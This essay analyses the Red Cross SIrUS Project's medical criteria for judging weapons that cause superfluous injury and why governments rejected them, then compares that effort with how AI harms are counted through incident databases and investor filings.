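One such weapon was a hypothetical chemical that would briefly make soldiers unconscious or unmotivated without lasting harm. Unconsciousness seems to be a specific abnormal physiological state, so the chemical might fail criterion 1. Yet most soldiers would rather be unconscious for an hour than be shot. A criterion that excluded the chemical but allowed the rifle would be hard to defend as a measure of suffering.

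Coupland accepted that it was arguable whether the criteria applied. He replied that soldiers might use the chemical to make an enemy easier to kill with ordinary weapons, that the Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibited its use in war, and that nobody knew how to give everyone on a battlefield the right dose, when a larger dose could be a poison. The dosing problem is a good objection because it suggests that the harmless version could not exist in practice. The worry about killing unconscious soldiers is also serious, but it concerns how an army uses the weapon, and the project was supposed to consider only the effects of design.

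He had a stronger answer to people who said it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. A rifle kills only about a quarter of the people it hits. Instead of assuming certain death, the comparison should therefore be between near-certain blindness and that risk of death, along with a larger chance of a wound that surgeons know how to treat.

The group made an exception for weapons that disable tanks and ships. Such weapons have to be very destructive, and they often kill or badly injure the crew, so they appear to exceed the limits in criterion 2. Coupland wrote that this criterion could not settle the matter "because of the military need to use such weapons". Criterion 1 would still apply if, for example, a device gave the crew epileptic convulsions. The exception is sensible, but it meant weighing injury against military advantage again, which the medical baseline had seemed to avoid.

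### Hospital deaths and the 5% limit

Hospital mortality is the easiest part of the scheme to check, because the 1997 report lists the number of deaths for each kind of weapon. The figures cover 8,762 patients who arrived within 24 hours of injury. If *p* is the proportion who died and *n* the number of patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly the range of underlying death rates consistent with the data, allowing for chance.

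| Cause of injury | Deaths / patients | Hospital mortality | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments from shells, bombs and grenades | 118 / 2,926 | 4.0% | 3.3 to 4.7% |
| Bullets | 124 / 2,706 | 4.6% | 3.8 to 5.4% |
| All mines | 121 / 3,028 | 4.0% | 3.3 to 4.7% |
| Mines, patients who lost a limb | 55 / 890 | 6.2% | 4.6 to 7.8% |
| Burns | 19 / 102 | 18.6% | 11 to 26% |

The 5% limit lies inside the intervals for both bullets and mine amputees, so the long-run death rate might be above the limit for bullets and below it for mines that take off a limb. The death rate for mine amputees was 1.6 percentage points higher than for bullet patients, with an interval from just below zero to about 3.4 points. Mine amputees were probably more likely to die, but these data do not clearly distinguish the death rate for mines, the condemned weapon, from the rate for bullets, the baseline.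 If the death rate for bullets stayed at 4.6%, the ICRC would have needed records of about 9,600 bullet patients, more than three times as many as it had, to bring the top of their interval below 5%.

The choice of limit also determined the result for mines. In 1996 Coupland had proposed a limit of 7%, and mines were under it because 53 of 818 mine amputees had died, or about 6.5%. By 1997 the amputees' death rate had fallen slightly, but the limit was now 5%, so mines exceeded it.

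The comparison also makes mines look a little worse than they are, because it sets everyone with a bullet wound against only those mine patients who lost a limb, leaving out people who stepped on a mine and kept their foot. Coupland used amputation to identify people who had probably stepped on a buried anti-personnel mine, since the category of all mines also included anti-tank mines and mines that throw out fragments. That was a reasonable way to use the records he had, but it selected patients partly by how badly they were hurt. Hospital mortality was lower among all mine patients than among patients with bullet wounds.

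The evidence that mines are different was much better. In the 1996 data, 74.9% of surviving mine amputees had needed a blood transfusion, compared with 16.4% of survivors with bullet wounds. The amputees had needed 4.0 operations on average, compared with 2.1, and had stayed in hospital for 32 days, compared with 18. A third of all mine survivors had needed blood. Three of Coupland's original tests used similar measures, with limits of one month in hospital, three operations and transfusions for 20% of survivors.

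The 1997 criteria contain none of these limits. The group mentioned transfusions and repeated operations only when explaining criterion 1. It kept a death rate that hardly distinguished mines and dropped the numbers that did so most clearly. Criterion 1 still covers mines because a weapon that blows off feet causes a specific and permanent disability, but that judgement is about the kind of injury and doesn't depend on any of these figures.

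Burns are the clearest case for criterion 2, because the whole interval is far above 5% even with only 102 patients. A mortality limit can evidently identify a weapon whose effects are several times worse than the baseline, but it is much less reliable when the difference is small.

### A criterion with no percentage

Criterion 3 sets no threshold for the proportion of grade 3 wounds, so read literally, it would apply to any weapon that ever causes one, including ordinary rifles. The 1996 version had set the limit at 10% of those who reached hospital alive. When Coupland explained the criterion in 1997, he still referred to that figure, writing that conventional weapons produced less than 10% grade 3 wounds.

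The data only just support him. Grade 3 wounds occurred in 262 of 3,157 patients with fragment wounds (8.3%) and 509 of 5,138 patients with bullet wounds (9.9%). The interval for bullets runs from 9.1% to 10.7%, so the true rate could easily be above 10%.

The earlier figure for bullets was 254 of 2,814, or 9.0%. If the 1997 sample includes everyone in the earlier one, 255 of the 2,324 added patients, or about 11%, had grade 3 wounds. The rifle would have failed the original limit if judged on the added patients alone. The difference may reflect chance, a change in the fighting or differences in how surgeons scored wounds. In any case, a limit so close to the baseline would have been awkward to apply.

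Criterion 3 could mean that a weapon fails if it normally causes grade 3 wounds. This reading fits exploding bullets and buried mines, and it is probably what the group had in mind. A reviewer would then have to decide whether a rate of 30% or 60% was enough to count grade 3 wounds as normal.

### The people who never reached a hospital

Coupland estimated that fewer than 10% of the casualties in these wars reached an ICRC hospital. He also thought that civilians had more trouble than fighters finding transport. Confidence intervals do not account for this, because they are calculated as if the patients were a random sample of the people the weapons hit.

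Leaving out early deaths can make a more lethal weapon look milder. For example, two weapons might each hit 100 people and give 20 of them grade 3 wounds, while the other 80 all reach hospital. With the first weapon, 15 of the 20 reach hospital too, so 15 of 95 patients, or 16%, have grade 3 wounds. The second weapon kills more quickly and only 4 of the 20 arrive, so 4 of 84 patients, or 5%, have grade 3 wounds. Under a 10% limit, the first weapon fails and the second passes, although the first killed 5 people in the field and the second killed 16. A 25% limit on field mortality would not correct the result, since both weapons fall below it.

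Records from Kabul for 1990 to 1992 may show a similar effect. Among patients with chest wounds, 4 of 82 with grade 1 wounds died, and none of the 3 with grade 3 wounds did. For abdominal wounds, the figures were 9 of 120 and none of 5. These numbers are too small to prove much, but the ICRC manual notes that most people with grade 3 wounds to the head, chest or abdomen probably die before reaching hospital, so surgeons see only the relatively few who survive.

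Armies know more about deaths in the field, but their totals depend on whom they count as wounded. The manual gives two American counts for the Second World War. One recorded 724,000 wounded and 228,000 battle-related deaths, a fatality rate of 23.9%. The other recorded 593,000 battle injuries and 235,000 deaths, a rate of 28.4%. Much of the difference arose because the second count excluded people with light wounds. Both rates include deaths in hospital, so they are not directly comparable with the 25% limit. But the 4.5 percentage point difference between them is larger than the gap between that limit and the highest field mortality in Coupland's sources.

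Death rates also depend on how people use a weapon. In the Kabul records, 32 of 154 patients (21%) with head and neck wounds died, compared with 6 of 126 (5%) with chest wounds. If snipers in one war aim mainly at heads, hospital mortality from the same rifle will be higher there than in a war where soldiers fire from a distance. Averaging over thousands of patients reduces the influence of any one battle, but the average still depends on how the weapons were used as well as how they were designed.

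### Support from the medical profession

Doctors' organisations generally welcomed the project. At its 1996 assembly in South Africa, the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, had already promised to support international efforts to define objective criteria for measuring the effects of weapons. The association's *World's Doctors Reach Historic Decision About Weapons* announced that doctors should treat those effects as a preventable health problem.

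Two years later in Ottawa, the association congratulated the ICRC and asked its members to endorse the project formally. By April 1999, 13 national medical associations and 16 other medical institutions had done so. By endorsing it, they accepted the study as valid and recommended using its findings to decide which weapons cause superfluous injury.

These endorsements are good evidence that doctors found the medical approach credible, but weaker evidence that the criteria were right as law, because doctors have no special knowledge of what an army needs. The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on The SIrUS Project* (1998) also states that neither "necessary injury" nor "necessary suffering" is acceptable from a medical point of view. The legal rule, however, is based on the assumption that some injury in war is necessary. Coupland tried to reconcile the two by saying that doctors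 would explain the effects of weapons and leave moral and legal judgements to others. The association rescinded the resolution in October 2008, long after governments had rejected the criteria.

### The 1999 proposals

In May 1999 the ICRC invited government lawyers and military and civilian doctors to discuss the project. After this meeting and separate talks with governments, it revised the scheme and submitted new proposals to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which met in Geneva that October and November.

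The revised scheme separated what the group had observed from what reviewers should do about it. The group found that weapons that injure by explosions or projectiles, without targeting a particular part of the body, had caused field mortality of no more than 22% and hospital mortality of no more than 5%. Fewer than 10% of those who reached hospital had grade 3 wounds, and doctors could treat most injuries by established methods. The ICRC then listed effects that had not been common in the wars of the previous fifty years.

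| Effect | 1996 tests | 1997 criteria | 1999 list of uncommon effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the field | More than 25% | More than 25% | Inevitable or virtually inevitable |
| Death in hospital | More than 7% | More than 5% | A high rate |
| Grade 3 wounds | More than 10% | No percentage | No percentage |
| Disability | Inevitable and permanent | Specific and permanent | Permanent and specific to the kind of weapon |
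| Treatment | Not possible in a non-specialist hospital | None well recognized and proven | None proven that a well-equipped field hospital can provide |

The list kept diseases, abnormal physical or mental states and disfigurement from criterion 1, but excluded the expected effects of ordinary wounds. It made an exception for the disabilities that anti-personnel mines cause, because mines had made those injuries common. Many countries had banned the mines by then.

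Under the 1999 proposals, a weapon with one of the listed effects was not automatically unlawful. A state reviewing it would first determine whether the effect resulted from the weapon's design. If so, the state would weigh the weapon's military utility against the effect and ask whether it could reasonably achieve the same purpose by other lawful means without such effects.

For example, a reviewer might find that a new anti-tank missile killed nearly everyone inside the tank. She would then ask how important it was for the army to destroy tanks, and whether another weapon could do it while killing fewer of the crew. The 1997 report had allowed these questions only through a special exception. The exact limits also mattered less, because a reviewer who was unsure whether hospital mortality was 4.6% or 5.4% could still examine the weapon's purpose and the alternatives.

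The drawback was that the medical data no longer determined whether a weapon's injuries were excessive, because two states could agree on every wound and still disagree about whether the military advantage justified the injuries. The ICRC therefore also asked states to work towards a common understanding of the standards for reviewing new weapons, and to be more open about how they conducted reviews and what they concluded.

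## Why governments rejected the Red Cross criteria

Governments declined to adopt the 1999 proposals, although the proposals left them in control of every decision about their own weapons. A reviewer could have approved a weapon with terrible effects if the army needed it badly enough. Some of the governments' objections were sound, but the ICRC had answered the most important one before the meeting that ended the project.

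### The meetings of 1999 and 2001

The International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent brings together the movement's organisations and the states that have joined the Geneva Conventions. In its plan of action for 2000 to 2003, the conference encouraged states to develop procedures for reviewing weapons and, in McClelland's summary, to engage with the SIrUS Project for help in doing so. A government could study the ICRC's list of uncommon effects, reject all of it and still have done what the conference asked.

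The ICRC set out its proposals again in a January 2000 document, and a year later invited government experts to Jongny-sur-Vevey, Switzerland, to discuss them. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) lists twenty participating states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The experts met for three days and did not accept the proposals.

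Parks, a US Army lawyer who reviewed new weapons, represented his country at the talks. In *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms* (2001), he told an arms industry symposium in Arkansas that experts had "roundly condemned" the project in both May 1999 and January 2001. He said the ICRC then "reallocated its priorities" and let the project lapse.

*New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) was gentler, as one would expect given that two of its three authors worked for the ICRC. It says that the specific proposals "were not broadly accepted" in January 2001, but that all the experts acknowledged the importance of legal reviews. McClelland, a British Army lawyer with no stake in the ICRC's reputation, found several flaws in the project but also reported a general view that it had usefully drawn attention to legal reviews and the scientific evidence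 they need. "Roundly condemned" is therefore probably a fair description of how the experts treated the criteria, but not the rest of the project.

The ICRC did not publicize the defeat. When Sandoz opened another seminar near Vevey five years later, he listed the project among the ICRC's initiatives and described the 2001 meeting as a seminar on legal reviews (Sandoz, 2006, *Seminar on the Legal Review of New Weapons*).

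### Half the equation

According to McClelland, a legal objection caused the most unease at Jongny. The criteria measured injury but ignored the military need for a weapon, so they supplied "only half the equation".

He was right about the law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". Under this definition, no amount of injury is unnecessary in itself. A doctor with perfect records could not tell whether a weapon that kills 8% of the patients who reach hospital is the only means of stopping an armoured attack or does nothing that an ordinary rifle could not.

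Coupland had described the 1997 criteria in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, they distinguish the effects of conventional weapons from those of all other weapons, and lawyers and moralists can then apply their own judgement to that distinction. If so, doctors were offering only half of the assessment, and nobody could fairly complain that the rest was missing. In other passages, he proposed the criteria as the means of determining which effects are superfluous, and hoped that states could use them "without legal wrangling about certain technologies". Government lawyers seem to have taken the second description as the real one, which is understandable, since it would have left them with less to decide.

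The objection is much weaker against the 1999 proposals, which required reviewers to weigh a listed effect against military utility and the alternatives. This is close to the court's definition. The experts also considered this version in January 2001, since Daoust recorded that they based their discussions on the document of January 2000. McClelland cited that document, but he set out and criticised the four criteria of 1997.

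Perhaps the experts did not trust the change. Medical associations had endorsed the original criteria, and a government might have expected campaigners to keep quoting the 5% and 25% limits regardless of the newer text. A state that accepted the list would also have admitted that any weapon with a listed effect needed a special justification.

The 1999 version did have a gap, but it favoured armies. The weighing started only if a weapon had an uncommon effect. Suppose that two rifles disable soldiers equally well, but 3% of survivors have grade 3 wounds with one and 9% with the other. Both figures are within the range for ordinary weapons, so the reviewer would approve both rifles without asking whether the extra wounds served a military purpose. Under the court's definition, those wounds look unnecessary. The proposals would therefore have missed some weapons that the law forbids, while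 letting states keep any weapon they could show they needed.

### Who has the right to decide

Parks accused the ICRC of trying "to wrest responsibility for determination of the legality of weapons from governments". He said the United States and other governments considered this outside the ICRC's mandate.

States had guarded their responsibility for reviewing weapons before. Sandoz recalled that when they negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, they discussed an international mechanism for reviewing new weapons but could not agree on one. They agreed instead on Article 36, under which each state checks its own weapons.

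The ICRC had a reasonable answer to objections about its mandate. The statutes of the Red Cross movement task it with spreading knowledge of the laws of war and preparing their development, and proposing a definition of a vague legal phrase is a fairly modest way to do that. The 1999 proposals also left every determination to the reviewing state, so Parks's accusation, taken literally, does not fit them.

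This interpretation fits the project's politics better. Coupland had written that endorsements would provide a precise way to "focus public opinion" on a new weapon before anyone deployed it. A government could still have legally approved a weapon that failed a medical test backed by its own country's doctors, but it would have faced heavy criticism in the press. Parks may have thought this pressure would in effect take the decision away from governments.

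But his own speech shows why outsiders might want some influence. He told the manufacturers that a completed legal review was "money in the bank", since they could expect further challenges to other weapons. He also valued reviews as a way of complying with treaties, and the two purposes are compatible. Still, a review that a government commissions partly to defend a weapon does little to check that government.

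In *The regulations of weapons under IHL*, Boothby (2022), a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, acknowledged the common complaint that legal reviews amount to self-policing and lack transparency. Boothby still thought them the only realistic option, because national security requires states to keep the process confidential. The need for secrecy is real, since an enemy could learn from a published review what a weapon does and how to protect against it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a state did the weighing honestly. And one state's finding that a weapon is unlawful does not bind any other state, so states can keep reaching opposite conclusions about the same weapon indefinitely in confidential reviews.

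A fixed limit on injuries would have eased this problem, because doctors treating the wounded can count deaths and operations without access to secret information. The ICRC gave up that advantage in 1999 when it added military utility to the test, because only the army that wants a weapon can describe its utility in detail.

Sweden had found a compromise long before, in which doctors help review weapons but the government keeps the final decision. Since 1974, according to Daoust and colleagues, a government-appointed delegation of legal, military, medical and technical experts has reviewed the country's new weapons. The delegation decides by consensus and may call on independent experts. It can raise a problem with the government but cannot halt production of a weapon.

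### Doubts about the wound data

Medical critics at Jongny attacked the Red Cross wound classification using data from the project's own report. Parks called the project scientifically and medically flawed but gave his audience no details.

The Red Cross criteria were open to criticism because most casualties never reached an ICRC hospital and the proposed limits were very close to the figures for ordinary weapons. A statistical test in the 1997 report also found no significant difference in hospital mortality between bullets, fragments and mines.

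The classification was better supported than the limits, because surgeons outside the ICRC had been able to apply it to wounds from the Gulf War of 1991.

By 1999 the ICRC had dropped most of those limits, which should have answered much of the medical objection, but the descriptions that replaced them were vague. One reviewer may take a "high" rate of hospital deaths to mean 6% and another 15%, and a state that wants the weapon will presumably prefer 15%. The ICRC's data did not support precise limits, and the descriptions it could support did little to constrain anyone.

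Neither problem affects the project's simplest finding, that a few weapons injure people in ways that ordinary ones do not. A nerve agent and a mortar shell, for example, affect the body differently, and showing this does not require thousands of hospital records.

### Existing weapons as the standard

Pacifists and some doctors disliked the baseline because it seemed to approve of rifles and shells. Coupland replied that the project did not judge weapons acceptable or unacceptable, and that an attempt to limit the kinds of weapon used in war would fail if people rejected it for falling short of total disarmament. This is a good reply to a pacifist but a less good one to a lawyer, who may ask why suffering should count as necessary because it is common.

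Governments had little reason to resent a baseline that protected the weapons they already owned, but they had more reason to object to how it treated new ones. By the 1990s, military planners were interested in chemicals, beams and other devices that their supporters called "non-lethal". Such a weapon could fail the criteria because it injured people in an unfamiliar way, even if it injured them less than a bullet would. Parks did not raise this in his speech, so it is only a guess that this concern lay behind some of the opposition, but the governments with the most advanced research had the most to lose.

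The end of a siege in a Moscow theatre in 2002 bears on whether that suspicion of unfamiliar weapons was sensible. Russian forces filled the theatre with a powerful anaesthetic that was supposed to put everyone to sleep. Peter Herby, who had coordinated the ICRC's work on arms during the SIrUS Project, discussed the case at the same Sanremo conference as Boothby. He put the death rate at 18%, higher than that of chemical weapons in the First World War or the Iran-Iraq War. Conventional weapons kill about the same share of their casualties in the field.

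The comparison is rough because the victims were mostly exhausted hostages in a closed building, and the quality of the rescue affected how many survived. But it supports Coupland's earlier doubt that anyone could give a crowd the right dose. A label such as "non-lethal" describes what designers intended, and in this case it was a poor guide to how many people died.

### The Raufoss bullet

While the SIrUS Project was under way, the ICRC was also arguing with governments about a bullet developed by the Norwegian company Raufoss. The 12.7 mm round, fired from heavy machine guns and long-range rifles, pierces armour and then explodes and burns. According to Parks, it was meant to penetrate armour at least as well as an existing American round and to come close to the blast and fire of a much larger 20 mm shell. Its main targets were helicopters, low-flying aircraft and lightly armoured vehicles.

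In 1998 the ICRC questioned whether the round was lawful. The St Petersburg Declaration bans explosive projectiles that weigh less than 400 grammes, and the round weighs a small fraction of that. But armed forces have fired small explosive shells at aircraft since the First World War, and lawyers generally read the ban as covering explosive bullets for use against people. The argument was therefore about whether the round was such a bullet.

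The states that manufactured the round, Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States, pointed to its purpose. The ICRC pointed to its effects in tissue, and had carried out tests to show that it was an exploding anti-personnel bullet. At a meeting in Geneva, the four governments' experts called the tests flawed and insisted on a repeat. Parks said that the new test refuted the ICRC's claim. The United States updated its legal review in January 2000 and again found the round lawful.

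Parks conceded that the developer's material confirmed the round was meant for use against both people and equipment, though predominantly equipment. So even the documents on designer intent did not rule out firing it at a soldier. He also gave the rule on superfluous injury in its 1907 English wording, which includes the words "calculated to cause". The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the 1907 Regulations are the treaty text that binds it. The English translation is misleading and suits an argument from purpose, which the authentic French text does not support.

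The ICRC had a difficulty of its own, because in the 1997 report Coupland had written that anyone assessing military utility must consider a weapon's primary use, and had exempted weapons for disabling tanks and ships from the mortality limits. The makers of the Raufoss round could claim much the same exemption. That exemption makes sense for a helicopter crew, whom nobody can attack without destroying the helicopter, but much less sense for a man standing in a field, who may be hit by the same round from the same rifle.

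A 12.7 mm bullet will usually disable a person it hits whether it explodes or not. The explosion therefore adds little military advantage, which was the reasoning behind the 1868 ban, although defenders of the round could say that it also adds little suffering. The practical question is how often soldiers fire the round at people, which reviewers can't learn from blueprints or from tests on tissue simulant. A legal review can consider this as part of the weapon's expected use if someone records how often it happens.

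Parks told his audience in August 2001 that the ICRC had dropped its objections. This was at least premature, because the following month the ICRC submitted a report on respect for the St Petersburg Declaration to the states preparing a conference on the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. The ICRC's *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* records that the conference's final declaration referred to multipurpose explosive bullets. The reference did not prohibit them, but it showed that the subject was still under discussion.

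### The Swiss test for rifle bullets

A modern military rifle bullet enters the body point first. After some distance it becomes unstable and turns sideways, or yaws. Its broad side then pushes through the tissue and gives up energy quickly. A bullet that turns after 12 cm may pass through a forearm and leave a narrow channel, while one that turns after 4 cm may tear the arm open.

According to Parks, Switzerland proposed judging the legality of small-arms ammunition by how far a bullet travels in soft tissue before it turns, and setting up an international testing facility at Thun. Such a test is attractive because it judges bullets by their wounding effect, whereas the ban on dum-dum bullets covers only their construction. Coupland thought that a measurement of wounding would give scientists, designers, lawyers, soldiers and surgeons a common point of reference.

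Parks objected that the Swiss were treating a familiar effect as a new problem, since almost every military rifle bullet since 1899 turns in tissue. The standard American 5.56 mm bullets begin to turn after 11 to 12 cm on average. By his figures, about 70% turn at around 12 cm, 15% turn sooner and 15% turn later. He also accused the Swiss of presenting the 15% that turn early as the norm and then calling it illegal.

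If that is what they did, it was a mistake, because some shots from any rifle will turn early. But the average is not obviously the right figure either. Suppose two bullets both turn at 12 cm on average, with depths that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the depths vary, is 1 cm for the first bullet and 4 cm for the second, almost none of the first kind will turn before 8 cm, but about 16% of the second kind will. The second bullet will cause many more severe wounds to arms and legs, and a test based on the average would not distinguish between them.

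A workable rule would need to set a depth and the share of shots in which the bullet may turn before reaching it. The disagreement at Lucerne over "inevitably" and "normal" was about the same problem.

Parks also complained that the Swiss relied on glycerine soap, which preserves the temporary cavity that a bullet makes as it pushes tissue aside. In a person, much of that tissue springs back, so soap can make a wound look worse than it would be. Soap tests can still be useful, but someone would have to compare the results with real wounds before a lawyer relied on them.

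He gave his best evidence in a footnote, where he wrote that the Swiss criteria cast suspicion on two new small-calibre rounds for compact "personal defense weapons", although neither was anywhere near as lethal as the standard NATO bullet. If he was right, the test could reject a bullet less harmful than one it accepted. That can happen when a standard measures one step in how a bullet injures, such as its turning, and leaves out its energy.

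Parks was less persuasive about Switzerland's motives. He believed it had invented the problem to save its new ballistics range at Thun from post-Cold War budget cuts. He may have been right, but a country can propose a good test for selfish reasons. The countries whose ammunition might fail the test also had interests of their own, and Parks mentioned Russian and French bullets as likely to fail.

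He predicted that the proposal would fail at the December 2001 conference, and he was largely right. According to the ICRC, the meeting informally encouraged states to keep working to limit the wounding potential of small-calibre weapons.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers succeeded

In the same decade, governments did agree to ban blinding laser weapons, whose effects doctors had helped to publicise. Herby, speaking at the same conference as Boothby, recalled that by the late 1980s several states were well advanced in developing lasers that could blind soldiers, or systems that could attack both battlefield sensors and eyes. Few people had considered how to treat the victims, how a society would absorb large numbers of blinded veterans, or what would happen when an enemy acquired the same lasers.

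The ICRC held expert meetings on the subject over four years. Human Rights Watch, the World Blind Union and an American association of blinded veterans joined the campaign, and Sweden led the diplomacy. More and more states rejected the weapons as a matter of policy, and in 1995 they adopted the protocol.

Herby said that states prohibited blinding lasers because of their permanently disabling effects, while Coupland classed the protocol as a ban on a technology. Both descriptions are accurate, because evidence about effects persuaded governments to write a rule about design. The protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and expressly excludes blindness caused incidentally by other legitimate military lasers. Armies could therefore keep rangefinders and target designators that might sometimes damage an eye. A rule based purely on effects would have threatened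 that equipment.

The negotiators were willing to accept a medical threshold in the protocol, which covered one weapon that no army yet depended on. The protocol counts blindness as a serious disability if the victim's vision, using both eyes, is worse than 20/200, which means that he has to be within 20 feet of something most people can see from 200. The SIrUS limits, by contrast, would have applied to every future weapon.

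Two later treaties followed a similar course.

| Weapon and treaty | Evidence that moved governments | How the treaty identifies the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Permanent blindness with no effective treatment | Specifically designed to cause permanent blindness |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Mostly civilian victims, many of them injured after the fighting | Designed to explode when a person is present, nearby or touching it |
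| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Large numbers of unexploded bomblets that went on killing civilians | Designed to scatter explosive bomblets under 20 kg each |

Cluster munitions are a good example of foreseeable harm. Herby said that some of the most widely used bomblets had failed to explode up to 38% of the time even in testing. American bombing left an estimated 80 million unexploded bomblets in Laos, which have caused most of the roughly 20,000 casualties from leftover explosives there since 1974. Anyone with the test results could have predicted harm like this, yet for more than a decade only a few small organisations paid attention.

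The meaning of "designed to" depends more on the maker's intent in the laser treaty than in the mine treaty. An inspector can take a mine apart and see what sets it off, so the words describe a mechanism and the maker's motives hardly matter. A laser that dazzles sensors may be physically much the same as one that blinds people, so its maker can more easily dispute its purpose. The drafters partly addressed this by covering any laser that has blinding as one of its combat functions, even if it has others.

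### What survived of the project

At least one conclusion of the January 2001 meeting drew partly on the rejected criteria. Daoust and colleagues reported that experts saw a need for particularly rigorous, multidisciplinary reviews when a weapon injures by means other than explosions, projectiles or burns and has unfamiliar effects. This is a milder form of the SIrUS baseline, since an unusual effect calls for closer examination instead of condemning the weapon. Unlike the ICRC, the experts counted burns among the familiar effects, although burns patients had by far the highest death rate in the ICRC's hospitals.

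In 2003 the next International Conference committed states to rigorous and multidisciplinary reviews of all new weapons. The ICRC then prepared its 2006 guide, with comments from government experts in ten countries. Lawand and colleagues advised reviewers to examine health, among other subjects, including the likely size of the wounds, the expected death rate, and whether the design causes a specific disability or disfigurement. For weapons with unfamiliar effects, reviewers were also to ask about lasting changes to a victim's body or mind, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the injuries. All four SIrUS criteria are recognisable in these questions, but without the percentages, and no answer by itself makes a weapon unlawful.

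The effect of the questions depends on how many governments ask them. In 2002, Daoust and colleagues could name nine countries with review procedures. In 2006, Sandoz regretted that the great majority of states had sent the ICRC no information about their procedures, and Boothby later complained that too few states carry out reviews. Cost is one likely reason. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* points out that gathering evidence on a weapon's performance and health effects can take considerable resources, and that a state buying a weapon from abroad may have little evidence besides the manufacturer's claims.

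## Counting harms from AI systems in use

The ICRC based its argument on 26,636 hospital forms, completed by people who had seen the wounds. Nobody has comparable records for AI. When a hiring program rejects a woman, no hospital records the harm, and she may never learn that software made the decision. Anyone who wants to judge AI systems by their effects therefore has to use evidence that other people gathered for other reasons, mainly news stories, warnings to investors and companies' studies of their own chat logs. A few new laws require companies to report incidents, but so far these cover little of what AI systems do.

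### How an event gets into a database

Three public collections supply much of the data for research on AI harm, and all of them depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database takes news reports that people submit, and its editors merge reports of the same event into one entry. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also has human editors and accepts public submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that follows news outlets and groups their stories into events.

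In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions these collections use and found that they differ on events that harmed nobody.

| Collection | How events enter | Events that did no harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit news reports, and editors select and merge them | Near misses count as incidents |
| AIAAIC Repository | Editors select cases, some of which the public submits | Potential harm is enough if the event became public |
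| OECD monitor | The monitor groups stories from news outlets | These count as hazards, not incidents |

For example, the AI Incident Database lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a near harm, which only luck or circumstance kept from becoming an accident. Under the OECD's definition, it would be a hazard.

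According to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 brought more than the whole of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer press scrutiny. He added that journalists cover only some incidents, and that people submit only some of the coverage. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents, so the count could fall noticeably if two or three of them stopped submitting.

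Journalists determine which AI harms reach the databases, much as transport determined which wounded patients reached the ICRC's hospitals. But the bias is in the opposite direction. Many of the most severely wounded patients died before reaching a hospital, whereas a death is the kind of AI harm most likely to be reported in a newspaper. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) noted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. For example, if a thousand people each lost a little money to bad chatbot advice, the databases would probably not record it.

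Editors then have to decide what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues explained that a single entry hides the number of families affected, while an entry for each family would overwhelm the other entries in the database. The incident's start date is also unclear, because nobody knows exactly when officials introduced the faulty part of the algorithm.

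Such choices can change the totals greatly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The databases are therefore good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, and often of how it came about, but poor evidence of how common it is. They also do not always identify the product. Booth reported that the developer of the AI system is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. A victim of a deepfake scam on Facebook, for example, can name Facebook but not the program that made the video.

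### What companies tell their investors

Companies know more about their products than journalists do, and those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, must describe their material risks in regular public filings. They may be liable if they misstate those risks.

Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to test whether companies warn of the harms their AI systems later cause. They collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and a human coder checked samples. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after the event, the researchers looked for a warning about that type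 of risk, either before the incident or in the first filing after it.

In half of the cases (950 of 1,901), companies had not disclosed the relevant risk. They disclosed it for 67% of system failures, a category that includes errors, malfunctions and attacks. For social system harms, which damage the information people rely on, democratic processes or the distribution of power, they disclosed it in 2% of incidents (4 of 169). The cases where the risk was not disclosed include Google's search changes, which hurt Turkish news outlets.

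The rules for these filings probably explain much of the difference. They require a company to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important, a standard called *financial materiality*. Under the alternative, *impact materiality*, a company would disclose risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. A rule that requires both kinds of disclosure is called double materiality. A crash involving driver-assistance software can bring a recall and a lawsuit, and Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, but no individual reader can easily sue over a slightly worse supply of news.

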